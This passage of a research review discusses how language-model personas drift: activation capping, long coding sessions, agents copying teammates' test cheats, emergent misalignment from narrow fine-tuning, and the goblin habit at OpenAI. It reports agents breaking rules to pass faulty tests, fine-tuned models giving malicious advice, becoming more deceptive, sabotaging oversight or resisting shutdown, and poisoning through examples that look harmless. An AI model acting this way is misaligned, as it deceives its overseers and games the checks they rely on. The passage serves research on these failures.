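When the researchers replayed the conversation about consciousness with the same user messages and the cap in place, Qwen kept hedging and encouraged healthier behaviour. The replay is a fairly direct test, because the cap altered only the activations along the axis. But the reused messages were not replies to what the capped model wrote.

The larger test used 1,100 adversarial role-play prompts, which ask a model to play someone willing to help with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% according to the paper, and by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary of the research. Capping several layers at once worked best (eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80). Performance did not fall overall on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

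These figures may be a little optimistic. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds, then reported results for the best one on the same prompts and tests they had used to choose it. The tests also leave out the abilities that capping seems most likely to damage, such as writing fiction in an unusual voice or staying in character at a user's request.

The best threshold for capping was the 25th percentile of projections in a large collection of default and role-playing answers, which Lu and colleagues note is close to the average for the default persona. If so, capping also alters many ordinary answers, which conflicts with Anthropic's description of the method as a light touch that acts only when a model leaves its normal range.

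Yoo and colleagues calculate that a cap set for English would act even more often in other languages. It would change Qwen's default activations in all 30 other languages they studied, and would change them most in languages with little text on the web. They did not run the capped model in those languages, so the effect on its answers is unknown.

Capping also does not work mainly by making the model refuse. Earlier research found a direction in activations that controls refusal, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that the Assistant Axis is almost at right angles to it, with cosine similarities of −0.118 in a Llama model and −0.060 in a Qwen model. Consistent with this, refusals rose only slightly when Lu and colleagues steered models towards the Assistant. The models usually still discussed the subject but turned to harmless suggestions.

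All of these findings come from three models well behind the frontier. Each either had no training in extended reasoning or had it switched off. Researchers outside the companies cannot read the activations of the most capable commercial models, so they have to study drift in those models through what the models write.

### Long coding sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected such evidence from 57 real sessions of people using the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex CLI, some lasting thousands of steps. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy a short unrelated question, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant.

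A model asked about its favourite programming language might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but choose Python after a coding session. In the main comparison, which used one long session, the score fell by at least 0.30 points in 17 of 23 models. The newest models varied widely. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5's score fell by 1.20 points, while GPT-6's hardly changed.

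This need not contradict the finding that coding keeps models in place, because the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while a model answered questions about code. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask about the model itself, so the latest message was of a kind that tends to move models. Direct questions about identity still got the usual answers, and the main changes were in tone and willingness to state preferences. The change may not lie along the Assistant Axis, since steering an open model along one axis did not restore its scores.

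The effect was also already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through a session, and it declined slightly after that. Text from unrelated sessions, or from the same session in shuffled order, had a similar effect, so having real work in the input seems to be enough. In the main comparison, most of the models were continuing a session that Claude had written, so some of them may have been picking up Claude's style.

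The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average fall of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but five judges disagreed even about whether the scores had fallen or risen. Their combined estimate of the change was about 1% of the scale. They agreed more about which models changed most.

### Learning from a teammate's cheating

Examples in a model's input can change more than its tone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how AI agents respond when they see other agents cheat. An agent here is a model that works through a task in steps, reading files and running code. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and recorded each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Most of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

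Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests. An agent that could not finish the task honestly was supposed to stop and explain why. Cheating meant breaking the rule to pass the faulty test, which is a form of reward hacking. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, often with a label showing whether the system had accepted the code. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna from several experiments.

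| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by other agents | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A record containing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat with no label and no statement about what the system accepts | 64% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and almost always rejected | 34% |

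The contrast between 4% and 94% overstates the effect of the example. In that experiment, the records contained whatever the teams had produced, so agents were more likely to see a cheat if their problem invited cheating. Vaid avoided this in another experiment by planting the records. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of cheating from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time without the planted example and 86% with it, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rate went up from 17% to 58%.

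The 44% rate was already high because the instructions included a sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence and no example of cheating, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence.

Not every model followed the example. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid points out that other researchers found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

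Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents where each agent could see six neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But a single bad example does not spread on every task. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule.

### A new persona or a new idea of normal?

Vaid explains these results through descriptive norms, since people tend to do what others in their group do. The label in the record also gave agents a prescriptive signal by showing what the system approved. Both kinds of norm seem to matter. When the record showed a cheat with no sign of approval, 64% of agents still cheated. Approval raised the figure well above that, and rejection lowered it.

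A third influence is that a teammate's cheat showed agents how to pass the faulty test, which every honest solution failed. This has little to do with norms. When Vaid showed a cheat to agents working alone, as an anonymous piece of code, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Attributing the code to a teammate whose work the system had accepted made no further difference. Seeing how to pass may be why agents copied even rejected cheats.

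The agents' persona may also have changed. According to the persona selection model, a record full of accepted cheats is evidence about what kind of assistant works in this team, and an assistant that cheats on one problem should be more willing to cheat on the next. This happened within a single conversation, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat broke the rule on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not.

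However, the earlier cheat was still in the input, so an agent that had only concluded that cheating was acceptable there would have behaved the same way. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Whatever had changed was mostly in the conversation and did not carry over through the notes.

The effects of small edits also support the explanation that the models' idea of what is normal had changed. A note admitting that the test was faulty cut cheating by GPT-4.1 from 86% to 44%. In a team whose record had no labels, an honest teammate's warning cut cheating by GPT-5.6 Luna from 54 of 84 agents to 18. A character that had turned dishonest would have little reason to respond to either the note or the warning, although one that was only opportunistic might.

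Vaid also looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for a pattern that indicates permission to cheat. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (being told that cheating is allowed), agents scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels. The margins of error overlap, so the labels may have added little, but in both cases the model had moved some way towards treating the cheat as permitted.

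The simplest explanation is that the agents kept their usual persona and changed their estimate of what the setting allowed. Vaid did not measure their position on the Assistant Axis or ask them about anything except programming. If agents that had seen a cheat also gave worse advice about health or money, a change of persona would be the better explanation.

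## How small training sets redefine the default

A conversation can move a model away from its default persona, but the next conversation starts from the default again. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects carry over into every later conversation. Training on only a few hundred examples about a single subject can change the opinions a model expresses, its manner, or even the century it treats as the present.

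### Insecure code

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered by accident and reported in 2025, with a later version in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

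Any fine-tuning could disturb a model, so the main control is a matching set of examples with secure code. Costa and Vicente trained four models on each set, then asked them the original study's eight open-ended questions 30 times each. GPT-4o scored how well aligned the answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
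| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code did not lower the two GPT models' scores, so the flaws in the insecure code must explain the drop. The Qwen models lost 11 and 5 points after fine-tuning on secure code alone, so part of their drop comes from fine-tuning itself.

The blog post *emergent misalignment and emergent alignment* reports another control, in which the training examples kept the insecure code but the users asked for it in order to teach security. The harmful behaviour disappeared, which suggests that the model learns from what the code implies about the assistant's intentions. The result may not hold for every model, since Nadaf found no lasting benefit from an educational framing in a Qwen model.

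Later work showed that bad advice has the same effect as bad code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question they wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, again with a model's help. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each kind of answer and tested the resulting models on 44 questions. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical, so a wish for more power did not count.

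Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the areas made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Mild misalignment appeared even when only part of the dataset was bad. With the total kept at 6,000 examples, it appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong.

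The OpenAI researchers also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only a score for each of its own answers, with no harmful text to copy, but it still became misaligned in many of the areas tested. The researchers infer that training can easily produce broad misalignment, perhaps because the model already represents it.

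### Old bird names and German cities

Harmless examples can also cause a broad change. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported the bird-name experiment that Marks cited in defence of the persona selection model. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for three passes over 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the assistant replies with a 19th-century name that is no longer used. Afterwards, the model said that the United States had 38 states, which was last true in 1889, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

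In a second experiment, the assistant in the training examples used the German names of cities that were once in Germany and are now in Poland or Czechia. After training, the model behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. The effect is not limited to OpenAI's model. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports a replication in Qwen3-14B, using examples that only matched numbers with cities, such as 91 with "Danzig". None of the examples contained nationalist text, but the model began to bring up German nationalism unprompted.

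A third dataset trained GPT-4.1 to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish. The model then also gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Its internal features related to Israel in general became more active, while those for Israeli food did not. An attacker could use this kind of generalisation to poison a model with examples that each look harmless.

The "19th-century persona" that Betley and colleagues describe could be a collection of characters and habits that have only the period in common. They don't use the term to mean a single coherent character.

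### A change of character or a loss of range

Researchers disagree about what fine-tuning has changed in these models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation for emergent misalignment: a hidden bad persona, the intentions implied by the data, and the training process itself. The first two are easy to combine. Under the persona selection model, bad examples are evidence about the Assistant's character, so fine-tuning on them gives more weight to bad characters that the model could already play. Costa and Vicente call this reweighting.

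The main evidence for this comes from the OpenAI study. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to identify 2.1 million features in GPT-4o's activations, then selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad examples. They strengthened each feature in the original model and weakened it in the misaligned ones. Ten features had strong effects in both directions. In ordinary text, the most powerful one is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice.

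Many of these features turned out to represent kinds of speaker, which is more informative than their effect on misalignment, because the researchers selected them for that effect. The rise in the toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the main comparison. The rise was already visible when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the models' answers to the test questions still showed no misalignment.

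The features represent more than a single villainous character, so if fine-tuning reweights characters, it promotes a different mixture for each dataset. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention control over people or violations of privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Training on obviously wrong answers activated the "sarcasm in fiction" feature more than training on subtly wrong ones did, and produced more absurd replies.

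Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, which they call persona-model collapse. Part of their evidence comes from the role-playing questionnaire in which fine-tuned models moved towards the ends of the scale. Each model played 100 characters and, as each one, rated 30 statements from 0 to 5, ten times per statement. Costa and Vicente also used KL divergence to measure how far each fine-tuned model's overall distribution of ratings had moved from the original model's. The average was 2.03 bits after training on insecure code and 0.57 bits after training on secure code. The original models differed from one another by an average of only 0.19 bits.

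The researchers measured consistency as one divided by the average spread of a character's repeated ratings. It fell by 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. Ratings that varied after fine-tuning on secure code usually varied by one point. Large differences were more common with insecure code. GPT-4o's ratings for the same character and statement differed by four or five points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with two cases after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

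Other tests rule out some simpler explanations. The models trained on insecure code showed no clear loss of general knowledge in a multiple-choice exam. GPT-4o still correctly looked up a number in a shuffled table and replied with a single digit in all 300 attempts. The harmful content clearly affected its answers to a personality questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 5, where it chose an extreme rating 30% of the time before fine-tuning, 27% after fine-tuning on secure code and 60% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

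The evidence is weaker for other models and datasets. Qwen3's coherence score on the open-ended questions fell from 98.8 to 45.6 after training on secure code and to 51.2 after insecure code, so its answers became confused whichever code it learned from. In two Qwen models trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, the differences between characters' average ratings grew by only 4% to 16%, compared with 37% to 112% in the main test's four models after insecure code. The advice models had gentler training settings, which may explain some of the gap.

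### How to tell the two accounts apart

Costa and Vicente looked for a sign of collapse that reweighting alone would not produce. They gave versions of Qwen3 1,000 characters to play and recorded the activations for each one. They then calculated the participation ratio, which measures how many directions the differences between characters are spread across:

participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² ÷ (sum of the squared variances)

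If the characters vary equally in four directions, with a variance of 1 in each, the ratio is 16 ÷ 4, or 4. If one variance is 10 and the others are still 1, the ratio drops to 169 ÷ 103, or about 1.6. Moving every character the same distance towards malice would not change the ratio, because the differences between them would stay the same.

After training on insecure code, the ratio in the final layer was 10.5% lower than in the original model. This fall was about seven percentage points larger than the one after training on secure code, but averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a percentage point. These results come from one training run of each kind. Reweighting could also produce them if the Assistant's character affects the other roles a model plays, as Danilov and colleagues found in a small Gemma model. A more malicious Assistant would then make all the roles more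 alike without damaging the mechanisms the model uses to play them.

Costa and Vicente suggest an experiment that would be more decisive. A researcher would train a model on harmful examples while training it to keep its original questionnaire answers in each role. If the Assistant still became harmful but the other characters stayed distinct, including characters not used in the training, this would show that reweighting can occur without collapse. If the Assistant stayed harmless, the researcher would need to check that the extra training had not prevented the model from learning the harmful examples, which was the difficulty with Nadaf's experiment.

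How quickly a model recovers may also help to distinguish between the accounts. In the OpenAI study, further training on 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of GPT-4o's misalignment, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. This is easier to explain if the earlier fine-tuning had reduced the old Assistant's weight than if it had destroyed that character. Giving the repaired model the role-playing questionnaires would show whether its other characters recover as quickly.

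*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes simplified, artificial models that contain several ways of behaving. Training changed which behaviour a model expressed without changing the behaviours themselves. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it operates in GPT-4o.

### Closeness to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a third account, which doesn't involve characters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue that harmful training affects a model's answer to a question more the closer the question is to the training data. Using the model's activations before harmful fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate its answers for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset,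 the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. The same models showed almost no such pattern before fine-tuning.

That correlation is between averages for groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the variation between individual answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues made a related prediction using activations from before narrow fine-tuning, which accounted for 22% to 52% of the variation in alignment scores. Distance therefore helps predict where harm will appear, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

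Both the subject and the form of the training data matter. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as short computer functions, and insecure code as advice. Models trained on the same content as code gave about half as many misaligned answers. This may be why insecure code caused less misalignment than bad advice in the OpenAI study, since most test questions look more like requests for advice than programming tasks. The OpenAI researchers attributed the gap to how they had generated the data.

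Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that all these models acquire the same evil persona. They fine-tuned an Olmo model on different datasets and compared the directions in its activations that separated harmful from harmless answers. The directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medically trained model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

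They then compared fine-tuned models with models given a system prompt to be evil. On average, distance from the training data had almost no relation to how harmful the prompted models' answers were, but the correlation varied widely between models. It was 0.69 in a Gemma model and −0.66 in the Olmo model, where distance predicted the harmfulness of prompted answers as well as it did that of fine-tuned ones. The comparison is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches a model uniformly to an evil character. It is less of a problem for reweighting, since the Assistant's character can vary between contexts.

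### Why local training spills over

There is a mathematical reason to expect narrow training to affect other subjects. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues study how much fine-tuning a model on a few examples must change its outputs on other inputs.

A model with two weights can illustrate the idea. It multiplies each of its two input numbers by its own weight and adds the results. Suppose the only training example has the input (1, 1), and its output should rise by 1. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, so it raises both by 0.5. The output also rises by 0.5 on the input (1, 0), which was not in the training data. On (1, −1), the two changes cancel and the output stays the same.

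Spillover therefore depends on how strongly the other inputs respond to the weight changes that the training example calls for. Awasthi and colleagues call this the overlap, γ, and prove that under certain conditions

spillover ≥ c × γ² × the average squared change on the training examples

where c depends on how smooth and well behaved the model is. Keeping the weights close to their starting point does not remove the effect. If training in the two-weight example stopped halfway, the output would rise by 0.5 on the training example and by 0.25 on (1, 0), so the second change would still be half the first.

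The proof covers training with a squared-error objective on a small number of examples, in a regime where the weights barely move. The weakest direction that the training examples use determines the overlap, so the guarantee weakens as the dataset grows. It suits a dataset of 208 bird names better than one of 6,000 programs. Awasthi and colleagues tested it on linear and simple non-linear models, not on language models. In those tests, the distance between inputs did not predict spillover. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who measured the distance between activations inside a trained network.

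The theorem sets a minimum for how much a model changes elsewhere, but it doesn't explain why training on old bird names leads the model to say there are 38 US states rather than to make random errors about geography. Betley and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in pretraining. The pretraining data contains many speakers from the 19th century, but probably none who speak as if they were from that period only when discussing birds. A general change of period may therefore be a simpler solution than a rule about birds, even though both would fit the training examples equally well. They cite related work on bad medical advice, in which a narrow version of the behaviour needed larger weight changes than a broad one to fit the training data equally well.

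### From one rate to another

Betley and colleagues offer no general way to predict such changes, and *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes current predictions as relying on heuristics from earlier experiments. Researchers can make a more limited forecast when they already know which behaviour they are looking for. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that the rate of a trained behaviour in its own domain largely determines its rate in another.

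The relationship is a straight line only after a transformation called the probit. The probit of a rate is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area under the curve to its left. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, the middle of the curve. A rate of 84% has a probit of 1, one standard deviation above the middle, and a rate of 16% has a probit of −1. The transformation stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where percentages have little room to change.

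A probit-linear relationship has the form

probit of the rate elsewhere = intercept + slope × probit of the rate in the training domain

The table uses an invented intercept of −1 and two invented slopes.

| Rate in training domain | Its probit | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.5 | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | 7% | 11% |
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 84% | 1 | 31% | 23% |
| 98% | 2 | 50% | 31% |

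With the steeper slope, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe advice on the other subject 31% of the time. With the flatter slope, that would fall to 23%. The flatter slope helps only once the model has learned the trained behaviour well. When the model gives unsafe medical advice only 16% of the time, the rate on the other subject is higher with the flatter slope than with the steeper one.

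The researchers fine-tuned five models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to flatter users who asked legal or medical questions. They then measured the same behaviour in other areas, such as cooking and home repairs. For each of the 14 pairs of domains in the main analysis, a single line relating the transformed rates in the two domains fitted all five models well, accounting for at least 90% of the variation. Changing the learning rate, length of training, size of dataset or weight decay (a standard technique that discourages large weights) mostly moved a model along the line. These choices reduced the spread of unsafe behaviour mainly by making the model learn less of it in the first place.

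The slope of the line depended on which layers the researchers trained. When they trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 if they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 if they updated only the last three. Training the last three layers gave a lower slope in all ten pairs of domains for unsafe advice. But flattery spread almost completely whichever layers they trained, so a model that flattered users on legal questions did so about as often elsewhere.

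The line was less accurate for models that were not used to fit it. When the researchers fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth, the predictions typically accounted for 67% of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% of the variation in flattery. Each pair of domains also needs its own line, which requires training and testing several models first. A developer can use the method to predict how far unsafe medical advice will spread to cooking, but not to find unexpected domains to test, such as the telegraph for a model trained on bird names.

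### When narrow training stays narrow

Some models hardly generalise. After training on extreme sports, the OLMo model's slope for unsafe medical advice was only 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently across repeated runs in only two of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible.

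Their result seems to conflict with *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. The training data probably explains part of the difference. Insecure code is a relatively weak cause of misalignment. Turner and colleagues instead trained a model with 14 billion weights on bad advice, and it gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers remained coherent.

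Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment appears late, after the model has nearly finished learning the narrow task, and that stopping earlier often avoided it. In tests with medical data, early stopping prevented the spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases, although the harm was harder to separate from the task when their subjects were close. A probit-linear relationship could produce this pattern. A small rise in success on the narrow task, from 98% to 99.9%, raises the probit from about 2 to about 3, which can be enough to turn a negligible rate of misalignment on other tasks into a detectable one.

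If a fine-tuned model gives no misaligned answers to one set of questions, that is weak evidence that its training had only narrow effects. OpenAI's researchers trained a model to cheat on real programming problems, and it gave no misaligned answers to their 44 questions. But it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature became more active.

### Foreseeing side effects from the data

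Ideally, a developer would spot a problem by reading the data before training on it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Anthropic that a dataset for teaching business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which was discovered only after the model's release.

Ye and colleagues tested how well machine-learning researchers could foresee such effects. They showed the researchers training sets with known side effects and asked them to choose which of eight behaviours each set would cause. The behaviours included resisting shutdown, acting distressed and answering as if in the 19th century. Most sets caused several, and naming any one counted as correct, so random guessing would have succeeded half the time. The 21 researchers whose answers counted were right in 63% of trials, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right in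 86%.

The model's advantage comes partly from picking a common answer. About two thirds of the datasets made models resist shutdown more often, so someone who gave that answer every time would have done slightly better than the researchers. When only the behaviour each dataset was meant to cause counted as correct, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 57%, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for guessing. Larger models were not always better at the task. Some datasets failed to produce their side effect when Ye and colleagues trained on them again, which limits how accurate any prediction from the data alone can be.

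## When behaviour trained in one setting becomes the default everywhere

Training a behaviour under one system prompt can change what a model does under other prompts, just as fine-tuning on one subject can change its answers on other subjects. This can happen even though developers often expect the behaviour to appear only when the original prompt is present. The best-documented case of this in a commercial product involves goblins.

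OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. In November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common. This did not seem alarming at the time. The words became more frequent again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then noticed that many of them came from conversations with users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality.

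The system prompt for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as in other responses.

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, was higher for answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. If the words had no effect on the reward, this would have happened in about half. The percentage does not measure the size of the difference in reward, but GX-Chen and colleagues' formula shows that even a small difference can greatly change an answer's probability.

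The reward explains why the model mentioned goblins with the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the mentions came from other conversations, where the reward never applied. OpenAI tracked creature words in both kinds of conversation during training. As the words became more common with the Nerdy prompt, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

The rate of goblins can rise by the same proportion with and without the prompt and still be very low without it. For example, the rate would rise tenfold in both cases if it went from 0.1% to 1% with the prompt and from 0.001% to 0.01% without it. Training could produce this pattern by adding the same amount to the score for "goblin" whatever the prompt, because softmax would then multiply the word's probability by nearly the same factor wherever the word is rare. Adding 2.3 to the score, for example, makes a rare word about ten times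 as likely. We would therefore expect a parallel rise if the reward had changed something the model uses under every prompt. The rise doesn't prove this, because OpenAI did not report a comparison run without the reward, and any other influence that favoured whimsical metaphors could have raised both rates together.

### How the habit reached GPT-5.5

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to mention a creature. The model then mentions creatures more often in the answers it generates during training. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model still more likely to mention creatures.

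Fine-tuning on reused answers could spread a habit from one personality to the whole model. OpenAI does not say which system prompts accompanied those answers. If the answers appeared without the Nerdy prompt, fine-tuning on them would have directly taught the model to mention goblins by default.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words then became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and a further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words even more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction against them to the model's prompt in Codex.

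People outside OpenAI had mixed success in finding the goblins. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written before the company explained the cause, quotes Arena, a site that compares chatbots, as saying that creature words had become more common over successive GPT models in its own traffic, where no prompt discouraged them. The blogger's own tests found very few goblins. Asked ten times for a favourite word that begins with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.5 never chose "goblin", though GPT-5.2 chose it eight times. GPT-5.5 also never mentioned goblins in ten answers about what it would like to discuss in a conversation on fantasy and adventure.

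The blogger took this as evidence that preference training had not caused the habit. But ten answers are too few to detect a rare habit. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, a test of ten answers will miss them about 90% of the time. The test also asked for single-word answers, which could not show a habit of using goblins as metaphors.

### A default shared by every persona

The goblins were one of the cases that led Zhao and colleagues to propose the Persona Hierarchy Model in October 2026. They suggest that a model has one default persona, which influences its behaviour under every prompt, and local personas for particular contexts. If the training prompt keeps the model close to its default persona, fine-tuning changes that persona and the new behaviour spreads to other contexts. If the prompt brings out a very different persona, fine-tuning may change only that local persona.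 The idea fits their observation that system prompts only partly override a model's default behaviour.

To test the theory, the researchers fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, keeping mathematical reasoning short, flattery and reward hacking. For flattery, they trained the models to praise users who had correctly worked out the greatest common divisor of two numbers, then tested how often the models confirmed wrong answers. Reward hacking here meant writing code that recognises the visible test cases without solving the problem.

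For each behaviour, they trained each model separately under 15 system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. The training examples for a behaviour stayed the same and only the prompt changed. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, ordinary jobs such as secretary and merchant, and stranger roles such as an echo of extinct societies.

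Zhao and colleagues then measured narrowness, or how much more often a trained behaviour appears in its training context than in other contexts:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

Narrowness is the rate of a behaviour under its training prompt minus the average rate under other prompts, excluding any that ask for the behaviour. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt, and in 10%, 20% and 30% of answers under three others. The other rates average 20%, so the narrowness is 40 percentage points. It would be zero if the rate were 60% under every prompt, but also if the model had learned nothing, so the measure makes sense only alongside the rates.

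The training prompt strongly affected how far the behaviour spread to other prompts. After goblin training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a narrowness of 16.6 points. In a later experiment with three other training prompts, the rates averaged 63.8% under the training prompt and 0.4% under others.

Narrowness also depends on how well a model has learned the behaviour. On the probit line with a slope of 0.5 in the earlier example, narrowness rises from 9 to 34 to 53 points as the rate in the training domain rises from 16% to 50% to 84%. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* compared subjects rather than system prompts, so the same pattern may not hold for system prompts. Even if it does, a difference in learning cannot explain the gap between the goblin models, because their rates under the training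 prompts were similar.

### Distance from the default

The theory predicts that the training prompts furthest from the default persona should give the narrowest results. To measure this distance before fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues gave each model 10,000 passages of web text under each prompt. They recorded the activations in a band of middle layers at the last token before the model starts its answer, then averaged them. The distance between a prompt and the default is one minus the cosine similarity of their averages.

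Greater distance from the default went with narrower behaviour. The average correlation across the four behaviours was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's abstract reverses this result by describing it as a correlation with similarity to the default. Rank correlations, which give less weight to extreme prompts, were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47. Even Qwen's correlation of 0.72 leaves about half of the variation in narrowness unexplained.

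The 120 models also provide less evidence than 120 independent results would. A prompt's distance from the default is the same whichever behaviour the researchers train, so each model supplies only about 15 different distances. A single unusual prompt could affect all four correlations. Zhao and colleagues note that the strength of the relationship varies between datasets, and they recommend using distance only to rank training contexts, not to calculate how far a behaviour will spread.

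Another of their experiments shows that a distinctive prompt isn't enough to confine a behaviour. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, with a fixed system prompt in each run, and then asked the model questions unrelated to finance.

| System prompt during training | Misaligned answers with that prompt | Misaligned answers with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
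| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% |
| A random deployment code | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% |
| The role of a homunculus, a being made by alchemy | 67.0% | 27.7% |
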